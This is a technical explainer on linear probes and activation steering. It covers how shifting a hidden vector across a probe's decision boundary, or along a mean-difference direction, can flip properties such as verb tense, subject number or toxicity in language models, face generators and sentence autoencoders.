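# Flipping a property of a hidden vector by shifting it across a linear probe's decision boundary

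## Hidden vectors, linear probes and the question a flip is meant to answer

A neural network that processes text represents each sentence as lists of numbers and computes its output from them. The list at a given layer of the network and position in the text is called a hidden vector, written h. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden vectors. It uses only h to predict, for instance, whether a sentence is in the past or present tense, or whether its subject is singular or plural. These probes are often right, which means that h contains this information.

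A probe also defines a direction, and moving h far enough along it changes the probe's prediction. If the rest of the network then runs as usual on the altered vector, its output sometimes changes too. For example, a model that was about to write "is" writes "are". Such a change of the property in the output is called a flip. It helps answer whether the network itself relies on the information that the probe detects, which the probe's accuracy does not establish.

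### Layers, positions and bottlenecks

Where a hidden vector is found depends on the type of network. A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a hidden vector called its state, which it computes at each word from the previous state and the new word. After five words, that state contains everything the network has retained from them. A bidirectional version makes one pass from each end of the sentence and joins the two vectors at every word.

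A transformer, the architecture behind present-day language models, holds a separate vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe the sequence of vectors as a residual stream, to which each layer adds its own contribution:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

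Attention brings in information from other token positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms each position on its own. Because the layers add to the stream, something layer 5 added may still be present at layer 20, and attention may have copied it to other positions. A 24-layer model that processes ten tokens produces 240 hidden vectors, and the subject's grammatical number could be encoded in many of them.

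An experimenter therefore has to choose a layer and a position. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers choose by rule of thumb or by an exhaustive sweep. A full sweep requires a separate probe for every combination of layer and position. In one earlier result, probes for spatial and temporal information improved over the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. However, the layer and position where a probe works best may not be a good place to intervene.

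The simplest case is an encoder-decoder that passes its whole input through one vector. The encoder compresses a sentence into this fixed-size vector, and the decoder uses it to generate a translation or, in an autoencoder, to reproduce the original sentence. If someone changes the tense encoded in the vector, the decoder has no other copy of the input from which to recover the original tense.

### How a probe learns tense and number

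A linear probe consists of a weight vector w, with one weight for each entry of h, and a single number b. It computes the score w·h + b and predicts one class, say past, if the score is positive and the other class if it is negative. The vectors whose score is zero form a flat surface called the decision boundary. The weight vector w is perpendicular to that surface and is also called the probe direction.

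To train the probe, researchers run the network on labelled sentences, save the hidden vectors, and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen. They then measure accuracy on sentences not used in training, because a probe with hundreds of weights can score well on the training sentences by fitting accidental patterns in them.

Much of this work goes back to ten tasks for sentence encoders that Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*. Three of them concern the tense of the main verb, the grammatical number of the subject and the grammatical number of the direct object. The sentences come from a corpus of books and run from 5 to 28 words, and an automatic parser supplied the labels. The probe's only input is the encoder's vector for the whole sentence. Each task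 has 100,000 sentences for training, 10,000 for tuning and 10,000 for testing, with half in each class, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The verb or noun that carries the label never occurs in both the training and the test set, so a probe gains nothing on the test set from learning that "walked" is a past form.

The table gives test accuracies (%) from Conneau and colleagues for linear probes on several kinds of sentence vector. The three encoders are bidirectional recurrent networks of the same design.

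| Sentence vector | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ready-made word vectors | 87.8 | 81.9 | 79.3 |
| Encoder with random, untrained weights | 88.7 | 84.6 | 81.7 |
| Encoder trained to reproduce its input | 85.7 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Encoder trained to translate into French | 87.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| *Parser labels that a human check confirmed* | 85.0 | 88.0 | 86.5 |

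The last row is a rough ceiling. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task by hand and found that the parser had mislabelled 12 to 15 per cent of them. (A sample of 200 carries an error of two or three points, so not much hangs on a probe that scores 88 against a ceiling of 85.)

The tense column is the exception, because an untrained encoder does slightly better than one trained on some two million sentence pairs. A plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order, does as well as the trained encoder. The reason is that ordinary English is redundant in how it marks tense. In 95.2 per cent of the tense test sentences, the tense of the main verb is also the majority tense of the whole sentence, so a probe can reach its score by detecting whether most of the verbs are in the past tense. The corresponding figures for subject and object number are 75.9 and 78.7 per cent,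 and training on translation does help there. Bacon and Regier (2018), in *Probing sentence embeddings for structure-dependent tense*, studied main-clause tense because it depends on syntactic structure, which a count of verb forms does not capture.

Researchers still use these tasks. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) trained linear probes on them at every layer of six transformer language models. They gave each probe the residual-stream vector at the last token, the only position where these models can attend to the entire sentence.

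### Accuracy without use

The tense figures illustrate one way an accurate probe can be misleading, which is by relying on a correlate of the property. Shifting a hidden vector along such a probe's direction would change whatever the network encodes about the general pastness of the sentence, but the tense of the main verb might or might not change with it.

A probe may also learn the property itself instead of reading it from the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. On vectors from the recurrent language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2 on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its high accuracy on real labels was much weaker evidence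 about the vectors. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that random word labels do not carry over easily to properties of whole sentences. For tense and number, using different target words in training and test partly serves the same purpose. Control probes are still used, for example on subject–verb agreement in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026).

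Even a sound probe may detect information that the network stores but never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) created this situation in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the encoders for tense and compared them with encoders trained on the same amount of ordinary, mixed data. With one recurrent design, the probe scored 82.8 per cent on the restricted encoder and 82.9 on the ordinary one. The scores for subject number (78.8 against 79.5) and object number (75.5 against 76.1) were nearly as close.

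Most of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started encoders from random word vectors, probe accuracy on tense fell from about 82 to about 61 per cent. The restricted and ordinary encoders still scored alike, however, and still above chance. In an artificial task, they had networks compare the first letters of two strings and scattered an irrelevant letter "c" through half of the strings at random. A probe could tell which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. A probe's success in finding a property therefore does not show that the task needs it. Their probes had a hidden layer, so the experiment does not show how much of the stored information a linear probe could recover.

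Low probe accuracy is also unreliable as evidence that a model doesn't use a property. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image transformers that count objects, changing the middle-layer vectors at the objects' positions affected the predicted count, even though probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same positions, but changing the vectors there no longer affected the prediction. A plausible explanation is that attention had by then already carried the information to the position from which the network makes its prediction.

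Language models show similar gaps between decoding and causal influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested a true/false probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the probe direction into many smaller components and ranked them by their weight in the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Switching off components that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's output in up to 27 per cent of cases, against 6 per cent for components that ranked high only by probe weight and 1 per cent for random ones. The size of the gap also differs between models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), which studies relations between a concept and its parent category, two Llama models did fairly well on both decoding and causal influence, while Qwen3 14B often had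 reasonable decoding accuracy but weak influence on the words the model predicted.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The network represents tense" can mean that tense is decodable, so that some classifier, however complicated, can predict it from h. It can mean that tense is linearly decodable, so that a linear probe can predict it. Or it can mean that the network causally uses this linear encoding, with later layers extracting tense along some direction in h and using it to compute the output.

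For the Conneau tasks, the step from the weakest claim to linear decodability is small. On the translation encoder in the table, a probe with a hidden layer reached 89.5 per cent on tense, and the linear probe reached 87.8. The step to causal use is harder, because training a probe involves nothing the network computes after h. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, since the network's original task plays no further part once researchers have saved the hidden vectors.

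The linear representation hypothesis, a popular assumption, holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in h, that the position of h along this direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding the direction to h changes the network's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The position of h along a probe's direction can measure a concept even when adding that direction to h doesn't change the behaviour to match.

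Even when a network uses a linear encoding of tense, a perfectly accurate probe can point mostly in a direction the network doesn't use for tense. Suppose h has only two numbers, and is (1, 1) for every past-tense sentence and (−1, −1) for every present-tense one. Suppose also that the later layers read only the first number, writing a past verb if it is positive and a present verb if it is negative. A probe with w = (1, 3) and b = 0 classifies every sentence correctly. If we move a past-tense vector along w towards the boundary, its score reaches zero at (0.6, −0.2). Just beyond that point the probe's classification changes, but the network still writes the past tense because the first number is still positive. The same is true at (0.2, −1.4), the mirror image of the starting point across the boundary. The verb changes only beyond (0, −2), where the second number is twice as large in magnitude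 as in any real sentence, and whatever else depends on that number may go wrong.

### What each outcome would suggest

Intervening on h tests whether the model uses the property, which a probe's accuracy cannot show. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, sets the demanding standard that the output after the shift should match what the model would have done if the input had really been different. For subject number, a singular sentence with a shifted vector should continue as its plural counterpart would, with the verb changed and the rest left as it was. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) separates the subject's number, which governs the choice between "is" and "are", from the number of other nouns nearby, which should not affect the verb. A shift that makes the verb plural but also garbles the sentence has side effects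 and is less successful.

A flip suggests that the later layers read the property from this vector, along a direction close to the probe's. A partial effect, where the verb changes in only some sentences, or "are" becomes more likely but remains less likely than "is", suggests that the probe direction only partly overlaps with the one the network uses. It could equally mean that other layers or positions hold copies of the property, or that the shift was too small. No effect suggests that the network stores the information but does not use it.

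Each of these readings can be wrong. In the two-number example, there is no effect at the boundary even though the network uses a linear encoding of tense. Redundant copies in a transformer can produce the same result. Barez and colleagues warn that a flip may occur because the added vector disturbs several things at once or works through a pathway that the network does not normally use for the property.

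Early experiments reached different conclusions about whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Belinkov contrasts two of them. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's hidden vectors, which improved its subject–verb agreement, and concluded that probes can identify information the model uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that removing what the probes had found often did less damage than their accuracy would suggest, and concluded that high accuracy does not guarantee that the model uses the information. The two studies differed in the network, the property and the kind of intervention, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The eight cases that follow test these conclusions on properties from verb tense to the state of a board game.

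## How the shift is computed and how far it should go

Adding a vector to h flips the probe's prediction if it changes the sign of the score s = w·h + b. The shortest such vector is simple to calculate, and most methods build on that calculation. They differ in how far they move h and in whether they move it along w or another direction.

### The shortest move to a chosen score

Adding a vector d to h changes the score by w·d. For a given length of d, the change is greatest when d points along w or directly against it. It then equals the length of d times ‖w‖, the length of w. So the shortest shift that takes the score from s to a chosen value m runs along w:

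h′ = h + ((m − s)/‖w‖²) w

With m = 0, the shifted vector lies on the decision boundary. With m = −s, it is the reflection of h across the boundary, at the same distance on the other side.

If w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. Since ‖w‖ = 5, h lies 20/5 = 4 units from the boundary. Subtracting (20/25)w = 0.8w from h gives the boundary point (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting 1.6w gives the reflection (−1.8, −2.4), whose score is −20.

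Many probes convert the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so a target probability p corresponds to the target score m = ln(p/(1 − p)). To bring the probability in the example down to 0.005, we need a score of about −5.3, which means moving h by about 5.1 units.

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) applies this formula while a language model generates text. The user chooses a permitted range of probe scores. If a vector's score is already in the range, the shift is zero. Otherwise, the shift moves the vector to the nearest edge of the range. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained probes for toxicity, negative sentiment and language (English or Spanish) on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and applied the shift at every layer after the eighth. Each shift is the smallest possible at its own layer, but the combined shifts are not necessarily the smallest possible for the whole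 network, because a shift at one layer changes the vectors at all later ones.

The formula guarantees only the probe's prediction, not the model's output. The probe scores landed in the chosen range for every model and property, but the output followed the targets less exactly. Lower targets led to fewer toxic or negative continuations, though even the most extreme targets did not eliminate them. Only the switch from English to Spanish covered the full range.

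The Spanish probe also worked less well on unfamiliar text. With Gemma-2-2b, an automatic classifier gave the output an average probability of 0.91 of being Spanish on prompts like the training data, 0.61 on parliamentary proceedings and 0.29 on computer code. Gemma often produced French or Portuguese instead. A probe trained to separate English from Spanish isn't trained to separate Spanish from French, so a shift can cross its decision boundary and still produce the wrong language.

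### Rules for the distance

The formula doesn't specify m. The table shows how five rules for choosing m shift two vectors under the example probe: (3, 4), which lies 4 units from the boundary, and (2.4, 0.7), 1 unit from it. Negative positions are past the boundary.

| Rule | (3, 4): distance moved | New position | (2.4, 0.7): distance moved | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | 4.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
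| Reflection | 8 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| Fixed target score of −10 | 6 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Fixed step of 5 | 5 | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| Step equal to the length of h | 5 | −1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Stopping just past the boundary changes h the least, but it works only if the network's output changes at the same place as the probe's prediction. The probe's training doesn't ensure this. For instance, the probe's constant b depends on its training sentences. If nine in ten of them are singular, the boundary moves towards the plural vectors, although the network hasn't changed. A shift that stops just past the boundary may then fail even though its direction is right.

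Reflection goes further and assumes that the two classes are roughly mirror images. This holds for the average scores if the boundary lies halfway between them. If the average scores are 6 and −2, reflecting an average vector of the first class gives it a score of −6, three times as far from the boundary as an average vector of the second class. Reflection also barely moves vectors that start near the boundary.

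Pham and Nguyen (2024) based the editing method in *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* on reflection. They trained probes with b = 0, so the boundary passes through the origin and reflection preserves the length of h. (In the example, where b is −5, reflection shortens h from 5 to 3.) They wanted to preserve the length because vectors within a layer of a language model have nearly equal lengths.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with true and false answers. Reflection alone barely changed accuracy, which went from 29.6 to 30.1 per cent in Llama 2, from 36.4 to 35.9 in Llama 3 and from 54.3 to 53.8 in Mistral. The full method also trains a small network to predict an angle for each vector, then rotates the vector by that angle in the plane that contains the vector and its reflection. This raised accuracy to 51.8 per cent in Llama 2 and 52.3 in Llama 3, while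 the change to 55.0 in Mistral was within the margin of error.

Geometry may explain part of the difference. If a vector's distance from the boundary is a twentieth of its length, reflection turns it by less than 6 degrees. But the angle network is also a second trained model, with four layers, so the gain should not be attributed to the probe alone.

A fixed target score puts every shifted vector at the same distance past the boundary, which ignores differences in how strongly real sentences express the property. A fixed step moves every vector by the same amount, including those that didn't need to move. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compared both with reflection. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to be dishonest or dismissive, and tried to restore honesty or compassion by shifting its vectors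 at one layer:

- The fixed step was a multiple of the gap between the two classes' average positions along w, and they added it at every token.
- The target was the average position of the honest or compassionate class, plus a multiple of that class's standard deviation. Only tokens on the wrong side of the boundary moved.
- The reflection also applied only to tokens on the wrong side, and could stop short of the mirror image or go past it.

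All three methods worked about equally well on the intended property, with honesty scores of roughly 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion scores of 71 to 78. They differed in side effects. The fixed step lowered performance on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations. The reflection did the least damage, and the fixed target did nearly as little, except when it pushed Llama towards honesty. In that case, the vectors for neutral text lay near the honesty boundary or on the dishonest side, so the fixed target moved many of them all the way to the honest average, whereas reflection hardly moves a vector near the boundary.

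These results favour reflection, but they don't isolate the effect of distance. The fixed step shifted every token, while the other two rules shifted only some, so part of the fixed step's damage may come from shifting tokens that were already on the right side of the boundary.

A step of the same length can also be large in one network and tiny in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the average variance of a coordinate within a class is about 0.01 in a Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. A step of length 1 is therefore ten standard deviations of a typical coordinate in Llama, but at most about a sixtieth of a standard deviation in Gemma. For this reason, they set the step as a fraction of ‖h‖, the length of the vector. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does the same, with fractions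 from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1, because vector lengths also vary with depth.

This makes steps comparable, but ‖h‖ reflects everything the vector encodes. If a few very large coordinates unrelated to tense account for most of the length, the step will be too large for tense. The standard deviation of the probe's scores is a more specific unit, since it measures variation only along w. But it depends on the sentences in the sample, and a narrow sample will make it too small.

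When a model generates text, the experimenter can shift every new token or only some of them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that shift only the first few positions or weaken the shift linearly or exponentially as the text goes on, and a rule that shifts further when the probe's score is lower. The total disturbance then depends on the number of shifted tokens and the length of each shift.

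### Searching for the smallest step that works

Since the probe doesn't show where the output changes, an experimenter may try longer and longer steps to find the switching point for each input. But this uses the output to choose the step, so a flip at some distance is weak evidence by itself, because a long enough push in an arbitrary direction might also change the verb. Testing random directions shows whether they need much longer steps and cause more side effects.

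A search can also miss the flip if a word's probability rises and then falls as the shift gets stronger. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which the shifted vector goes straight to the output layer. In that model, each word has a fixed sensitivity M to the shift. A shift of strength α multiplies the word's probability by e^(αM), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. A word gains probability as long as its M is above the current probability-weighted average of M. That average rises with α, so most words gain at first and then lose, and only those with the highest M keep gaining.

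Suppose "is", "are" and "were" start with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and have sensitivities of 0, 2 and 3. "Are" overtakes "is" at α = 1.15 and peaks at a probability of about 0.51 near α = 1.75. By α = 3, "are" has fallen to 0.31 and "were" has risen to 0.69. An experimenter who tried only α = 3 would find that the shift had changed the tense as well as the number, and would miss the cleaner flip at a smaller α.

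The peak's location depends on the input, so no single strength is best for every sentence. Real transformers have more layers after the shift and do not follow the formula exactly, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues confirmed the predicted patterns in experiments on eleven language models.

### Shifts that leave familiar territory

The network's later layers learned to process the vectors that its earlier layers produce. A long shift can create a vector unlike any of these, and the later layers may respond to it unpredictably. Most transformers also rescale each layer's input to a standard length. If the shift is much longer than h, the rescaled vector contains little of h, and the output depends mostly on the shift.

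Image generators show the limit clearly, because we know exactly which vectors they were trained on. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, introduced a method called InterFaceGAN. Their generators turn a list of random numbers, the code, into a picture of a face. The code is the generator's input, but it plays the same role as h. They trained linear classifiers to predict from the code whether the face would be smiling, old, male, wearing glasses or turned to one side. To edit a face, they moved its code along the unit vector n perpendicular to the classifier's boundary:

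new code = code + αn

On faces that showed an attribute clearly, the classifiers were 95.6 to 100 per cent accurate. On all random faces, accuracy ranged from 75.3 per cent for age to 90.3 per cent for pose. Moving the code gradually changed all five attributes. For example, the pose classifier had learned only two categories, but the edited head turned smoothly from one side to the other.

When the code went more than about 5 units past the boundary, the face no longer looked like the same person, because the generator has had practically no training on codes that far out. Each coordinate of a training code is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, so the code's signed distance from a boundary through the origin also follows a standard normal distribution. Fewer than one in a million training codes lie more than 5 units away.

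Side effects may start well before that limit. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) reports that small steps hardly changed the attribute and large ones changed the person's identity, so it used a compromise step size found by trial. In *Transforming the Latent Space of StyleGAN for Real Face Editing* (2021), moving a face along the gender direction also changed the person's apparent race from white to Asian.

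Shen and colleagues have a partial remedy. If n₁ is the direction for age and n₂ the direction for glasses, they move along n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂ instead of n₁. This direction is perpendicular to n₂, so the age edit doesn't change the glasses classifier's score. The method helps only with attributes that have a trained classifier.

Pham and Nguyen measured the damage that long steps do to language models, using inference-time intervention, an earlier method that adds a multiple of the mean difference to the outputs of selected attention heads. In Llama 2, a multiplier of 15 corrected 6.4 per cent of the TruthfulQA answers and turned 2.2 per cent from right to wrong. A multiplier of 200 corrected 14.2 per cent but turned 20.1 per cent wrong, which left the model less accurate than with no shift. Fluency failed at a much smaller multiplier. Llama 3's perplexity on ordinary text, where higher means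 worse prediction, was 12 without a shift and 17 with a multiplier of 15. With a multiplier of 50, it was 4,303 and the model wrote gibberish.

### Why the probe direction and the mean difference diverge

The distance rules all assume that w is a good direction to move in. The obvious alternative is the mean difference, Δμ, the average vector of one class minus the average of the other. In a good probe, w usually points in a different direction from Δμ.

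The clearest case is the linear discriminant, a probe with an exact formula:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

Σ is the within-class covariance, a matrix of how much each coordinate varies among vectors of the same class and how the coordinates vary together. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier can do better. Under these conditions, logistic regression, the most common way to train a linear probe, approaches the same direction as the training data grows.

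Suppose the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The formula makes w proportional to (1, −0.8), which is about 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes and can't be used on its own to predict the class. But it shares much of the first coordinate's random variation, and subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels the shared part. With normal distributions, a classifier that uses only the first coordinate is right 84 per cent of the time, and the discriminant is right 95 per cent.

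Now reflect the average vector (1, 0) across the discriminant's boundary. Its score is 1 and ‖w‖² is 1.64, so the reflection is

(1, 0) − (2/1.64)(1, −0.8) ≈ (−0.22, 0.98)

The shifted vector's probe score is −1, the same as that of an average vector of the opposite class. But if the network uses only the first coordinate, the value it uses is −0.22, compared with −1 for an average vector of the opposite class. Most of the shift went into the second coordinate, which the probe uses for cancellation, so the network's output may change only slightly or not at all.

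*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes the same problem in brain recordings. Suppose one sensor picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor's reading from the first's, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second sensor gets a large weight even though it picks up none of the brain signal, so a surgeon who took large weights as a sign of where the signal comes from might cut in the wrong place.

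They distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from the data, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in the data. A probe's w is a filter. To find the corresponding pattern, they multiply w by the covariance of the data:

pattern ∝ (covariance of h) × w

In the example, the covariance matrix of all the vectors together has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 0.8, because the gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate. Multiplying this matrix by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which points along the mean difference. The product always points along the mean difference for a discriminant probe, and using Σ instead gives the same direction.

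The calculation also corrects the shift in the previous section's example, where past-tense vectors were (1, 1), present-tense vectors were (−1, −1), and the probe had w = (1, 3). The pattern points along (1, 1). Moving a past-tense vector along it to the mirror-image score gives exactly (−1, −1), and the verb changes.

We can keep the probe for measuring the distance and use the pattern, or any other vector v with w·v ≠ 0, as the direction:

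h′ = h + ((m − s)/(w·v)) v

With v = (1, 0) and m = −1, the vector (1, 0) moves to (−1, 0). The shift has length 2 instead of 1.56, so it is not the shortest way to change the probe's prediction. But it turns the average vector of one class into that of the other, so every later computation, linear or not, gives the result it would give for the other class's average. The shift flips the property whether the network uses the first coordinate alone or performs the same subtraction as the probe.

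The weakness of the mean difference is that it includes everything that differs between the classes on average. For tense, that includes the other verbs in the sentence, so a shift along the mean difference may change those too. A probe can learn to give less weight to some of these correlates if they vary enough independently of the property, but we can't tell from either direction what the network uses.

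The angle between the two directions depends on the data and on the training. They coincide if all the coordinates have equal variance and no correlation. Otherwise, Σ⁻¹ gives the most weight to directions with little variance, which is one reason why shifting along the directions of some very accurate probes barely affects the output. With thousands of coordinates and fewer examples, Σ has no inverse, and a common remedy is to add a constant λ to its diagonal. In the example, w becomes proportional to (1 + λ, −0.8), so a larger λ brings w closer to the direction of the mean difference.

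Herbster and colleagues trained each probe on only 50 scenarios and found that its direction closely matched the mean difference at every layer. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was.

### When adding the mean difference is optimal

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) show in *Representation Surgery* that adding the mean difference is the smallest change that gives the vectors of the class being changed the same average as the target class. They measure the size of a change by the average squared distance the vectors move, and they compare all functions that multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector.

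However the function moves individual vectors, it has to move their average by the mean difference. The average squared distance the vectors move can't be less than the squared length of the mean difference, and it equals this minimum when every vector moves by the mean difference.

LiSeCo's shift is the smallest change that brings one particular probe's output into the required range. Giving the shifted vectors the same average as the target class is a stronger condition, because no linear classifier can then tell them from real members of that class better than by chance.

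In the two-coordinate example, suppose we move every vector of the first class by the shift that took (1, 0) to (−0.22, 0.98). The original probe now gives both classes the same average score, but a newly trained discriminant would still distinguish the shifted vectors from genuine vectors of the second class about 69 per cent of the time. After a shift by the mean difference, no linear classifier could do better than 50 per cent.

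The result has three conditions that may not hold in practice:

- **The class of each vector is known.** For biographies of men and women, Singh and colleagues had to predict the class with a separate classifier, which was 96.8 per cent accurate. For toxic text, they shifted a vector if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one.
- **Equal averages are enough.** The classes may also differ in how their vectors spread, and a nonlinear network could use that difference.
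- **Squared distance is the right measure of damage.** A short move in a direction to which the network is sensitive may do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

A second function handles classes with unequal spread by matching their covariances as well as their means. If the covariances are already equal, it reduces to adding the difference between the means.

Matching both the means and the covariances worked better in most of their experiments, though it had some drawbacks. They trained classifiers to predict people's professions from the biographies, and measured how much the rate of correct predictions differed between men and women. With vectors from Llama 2, the gap was 0.143 originally, 0.139 after adding the mean difference and 0.085 after matching the covariances too. With GPT-2, it was 0.168, 0.094 and 0.070, so most of the improvement came from adding the mean difference.

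In text generated by a larger version of GPT-2, the share of toxic continuations fell from 25 to 16 per cent with the mean difference and to 9 per cent with both. The text also became somewhat less natural, as its perplexity, measured with a still larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively.

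## Verb tense in sentence autoencoders

A sentence autoencoder reconstructs a sentence from a single hidden vector h. This makes it convenient for testing a shift, because anyone can compare the output sentence with the original.

### A tense vector from 200 sentences

In *Educating Text Autoencoders*, Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2020) trained five small recurrent autoencoders on 444,000 sentences of at most 15 words from Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. (This is a different Shen from the one behind the face-editing method InterFaceGAN.) The models turned each sentence into a vector of 128 numbers and received no tense labels in training.

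Shen and colleagues used a parser to identify each sentence's main verb and its tense. They then computed a tense vector v, which is the difference between the mean vectors of 100 past-tense and 100 present-tense sentences, not a probe direction. To change the tense of a new sentence, they added v to its h or subtracted it, which moved every sentence by the same distance, and then ran the decoder.

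The five models differ in how training arranges the vectors. In an adversarial autoencoder, a second network learns to distinguish the vectors from random samples of a simple distribution, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. The denoising version also deletes each input word with 30 per cent probability, and the decoder learns to restore the full sentence. Two other models add noise to the vector instead of the sentence.

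| Autoencoder | Tense flipped (%) | BLEU with the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising adversarial | 50.3 | 54.3 | 32.0 |
| Variational, with noise on the vector | 49.0 | 43.5 | 44.4 |
| Adversarial, with noise on the vector | 43.6 | 37.5 | 55.8 |
| Adversarially regularised | 17.2 | 55.7 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial | 9.7 | 82.2 | 37.4 |

BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100. Here it compares the output with the input to show how much of the sentence stayed the same. A perfect flip scores below 100 because the verb has to change. Changing only the second of nine tokens gives a BLEU of 75, and changing only the fifth gives 60. The adversarial model's score of 82.2 is therefore mostly a sign that the shift did nothing, while the denoising model's 54.3 is not far below what clean flips would score.

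One test sentence was "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge". After the shift, the denoising model changed "enjoy" to "enjoyed" and kept every other word. The adversarial model kept "enjoy" but changed "hookah lounge" to "brooklyn lounge". The variational model produced "i made up out in the backyard springs salad", which is in the past tense but does not keep the original meaning.

That last output shows why the flip rate alone is a poor measure. Shen and colleagues also asked people to compare the denoising and variational models on 200 sentences. An output counted as a success only if it changed the tense and stayed faithful to the source. The annotators set aside 34 sentences as unsuitable. On the other 166, the denoising model succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time and the variational model about 31 per cent. The flip rates measured with the parser were almost equal, at 50.3 and 49.0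 per cent, so most of the variational model's disadvantage comes from damage to the rest of the sentence.

The shift also changes more than the main verb. In a sentence where the staff "is" rude and the doctor "does not" spend time with patients, the denoising model changed both verbs to the past tense, as we would expect from a mean difference. This was also the better edit here, because changing only one verb would have mixed the tenses.

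A vector computed from just two sentences carries over much more than the intended property. *Optimus* (2020) describes a text autoencoder in which users can subtract one sentence's vector from another's and add the difference to a third. In its main example, this turned a singular subject into a plural one but also changed the topic from daily life to sport. Averaging over 100 sentences per class removes most such accidental differences.

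### Why accurate reconstruction is not enough

The plain adversarial model reconstructs sentences almost perfectly, so its vectors must contain the tense. Yet the shift was less effective at changing the tense in this model than in any other. Shen and colleagues explain this by looking at which sentences are neighbours, meaning their vectors lie close together.

Suppose an encoder must assign each of n sentences to its own point among n fixed points. If two sentences swap points, the decoder can swap its outputs at those points and reconstruct every sentence exactly as well as before. With the best decoder for each, all assignments are therefore equally good, so the training objective doesn't favour placing "i enjoy it" near "i enjoyed it", or placing past-tense sentences on one side of the space.

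In the extreme case of a random assignment, the tense vector would be pure noise. If the vectors follow a standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions, their typical length is about 11.3, and the averages of two random groups of 100 differ by a vector of length 1.6 by chance. Adding this difference vector would move h a short way in an arbitrary direction.

Deleting words breaks the tie between assignments. If the verb is deleted from "i enjoy it" and "i enjoyed it", both become "i it", and the decoder has to give some probability to each original. The proof uses four sentences that form two similar pairs, and a simplified deletion step that leaves a sentence unchanged half the time and turns it into its partner half the time. Whichever member of a pair the encoder receives, the decoder does best by giving each member a probability of one half. The ideal output is therefore the same at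 both of the pair's points and completely different at the other pair's points.

Shen and colleagues also assume a limit on how quickly the decoder's output can change. Between any two vectors, the log-probability of a sentence changes by at most a constant L times the distance between them. Vectors that need different outputs therefore shouldn't be close together, because the decoder would have to compromise between them. The best assignment places similar sentences next to each other and keeps dissimilar ones apart. A further theorem extends the argument to larger clusters.

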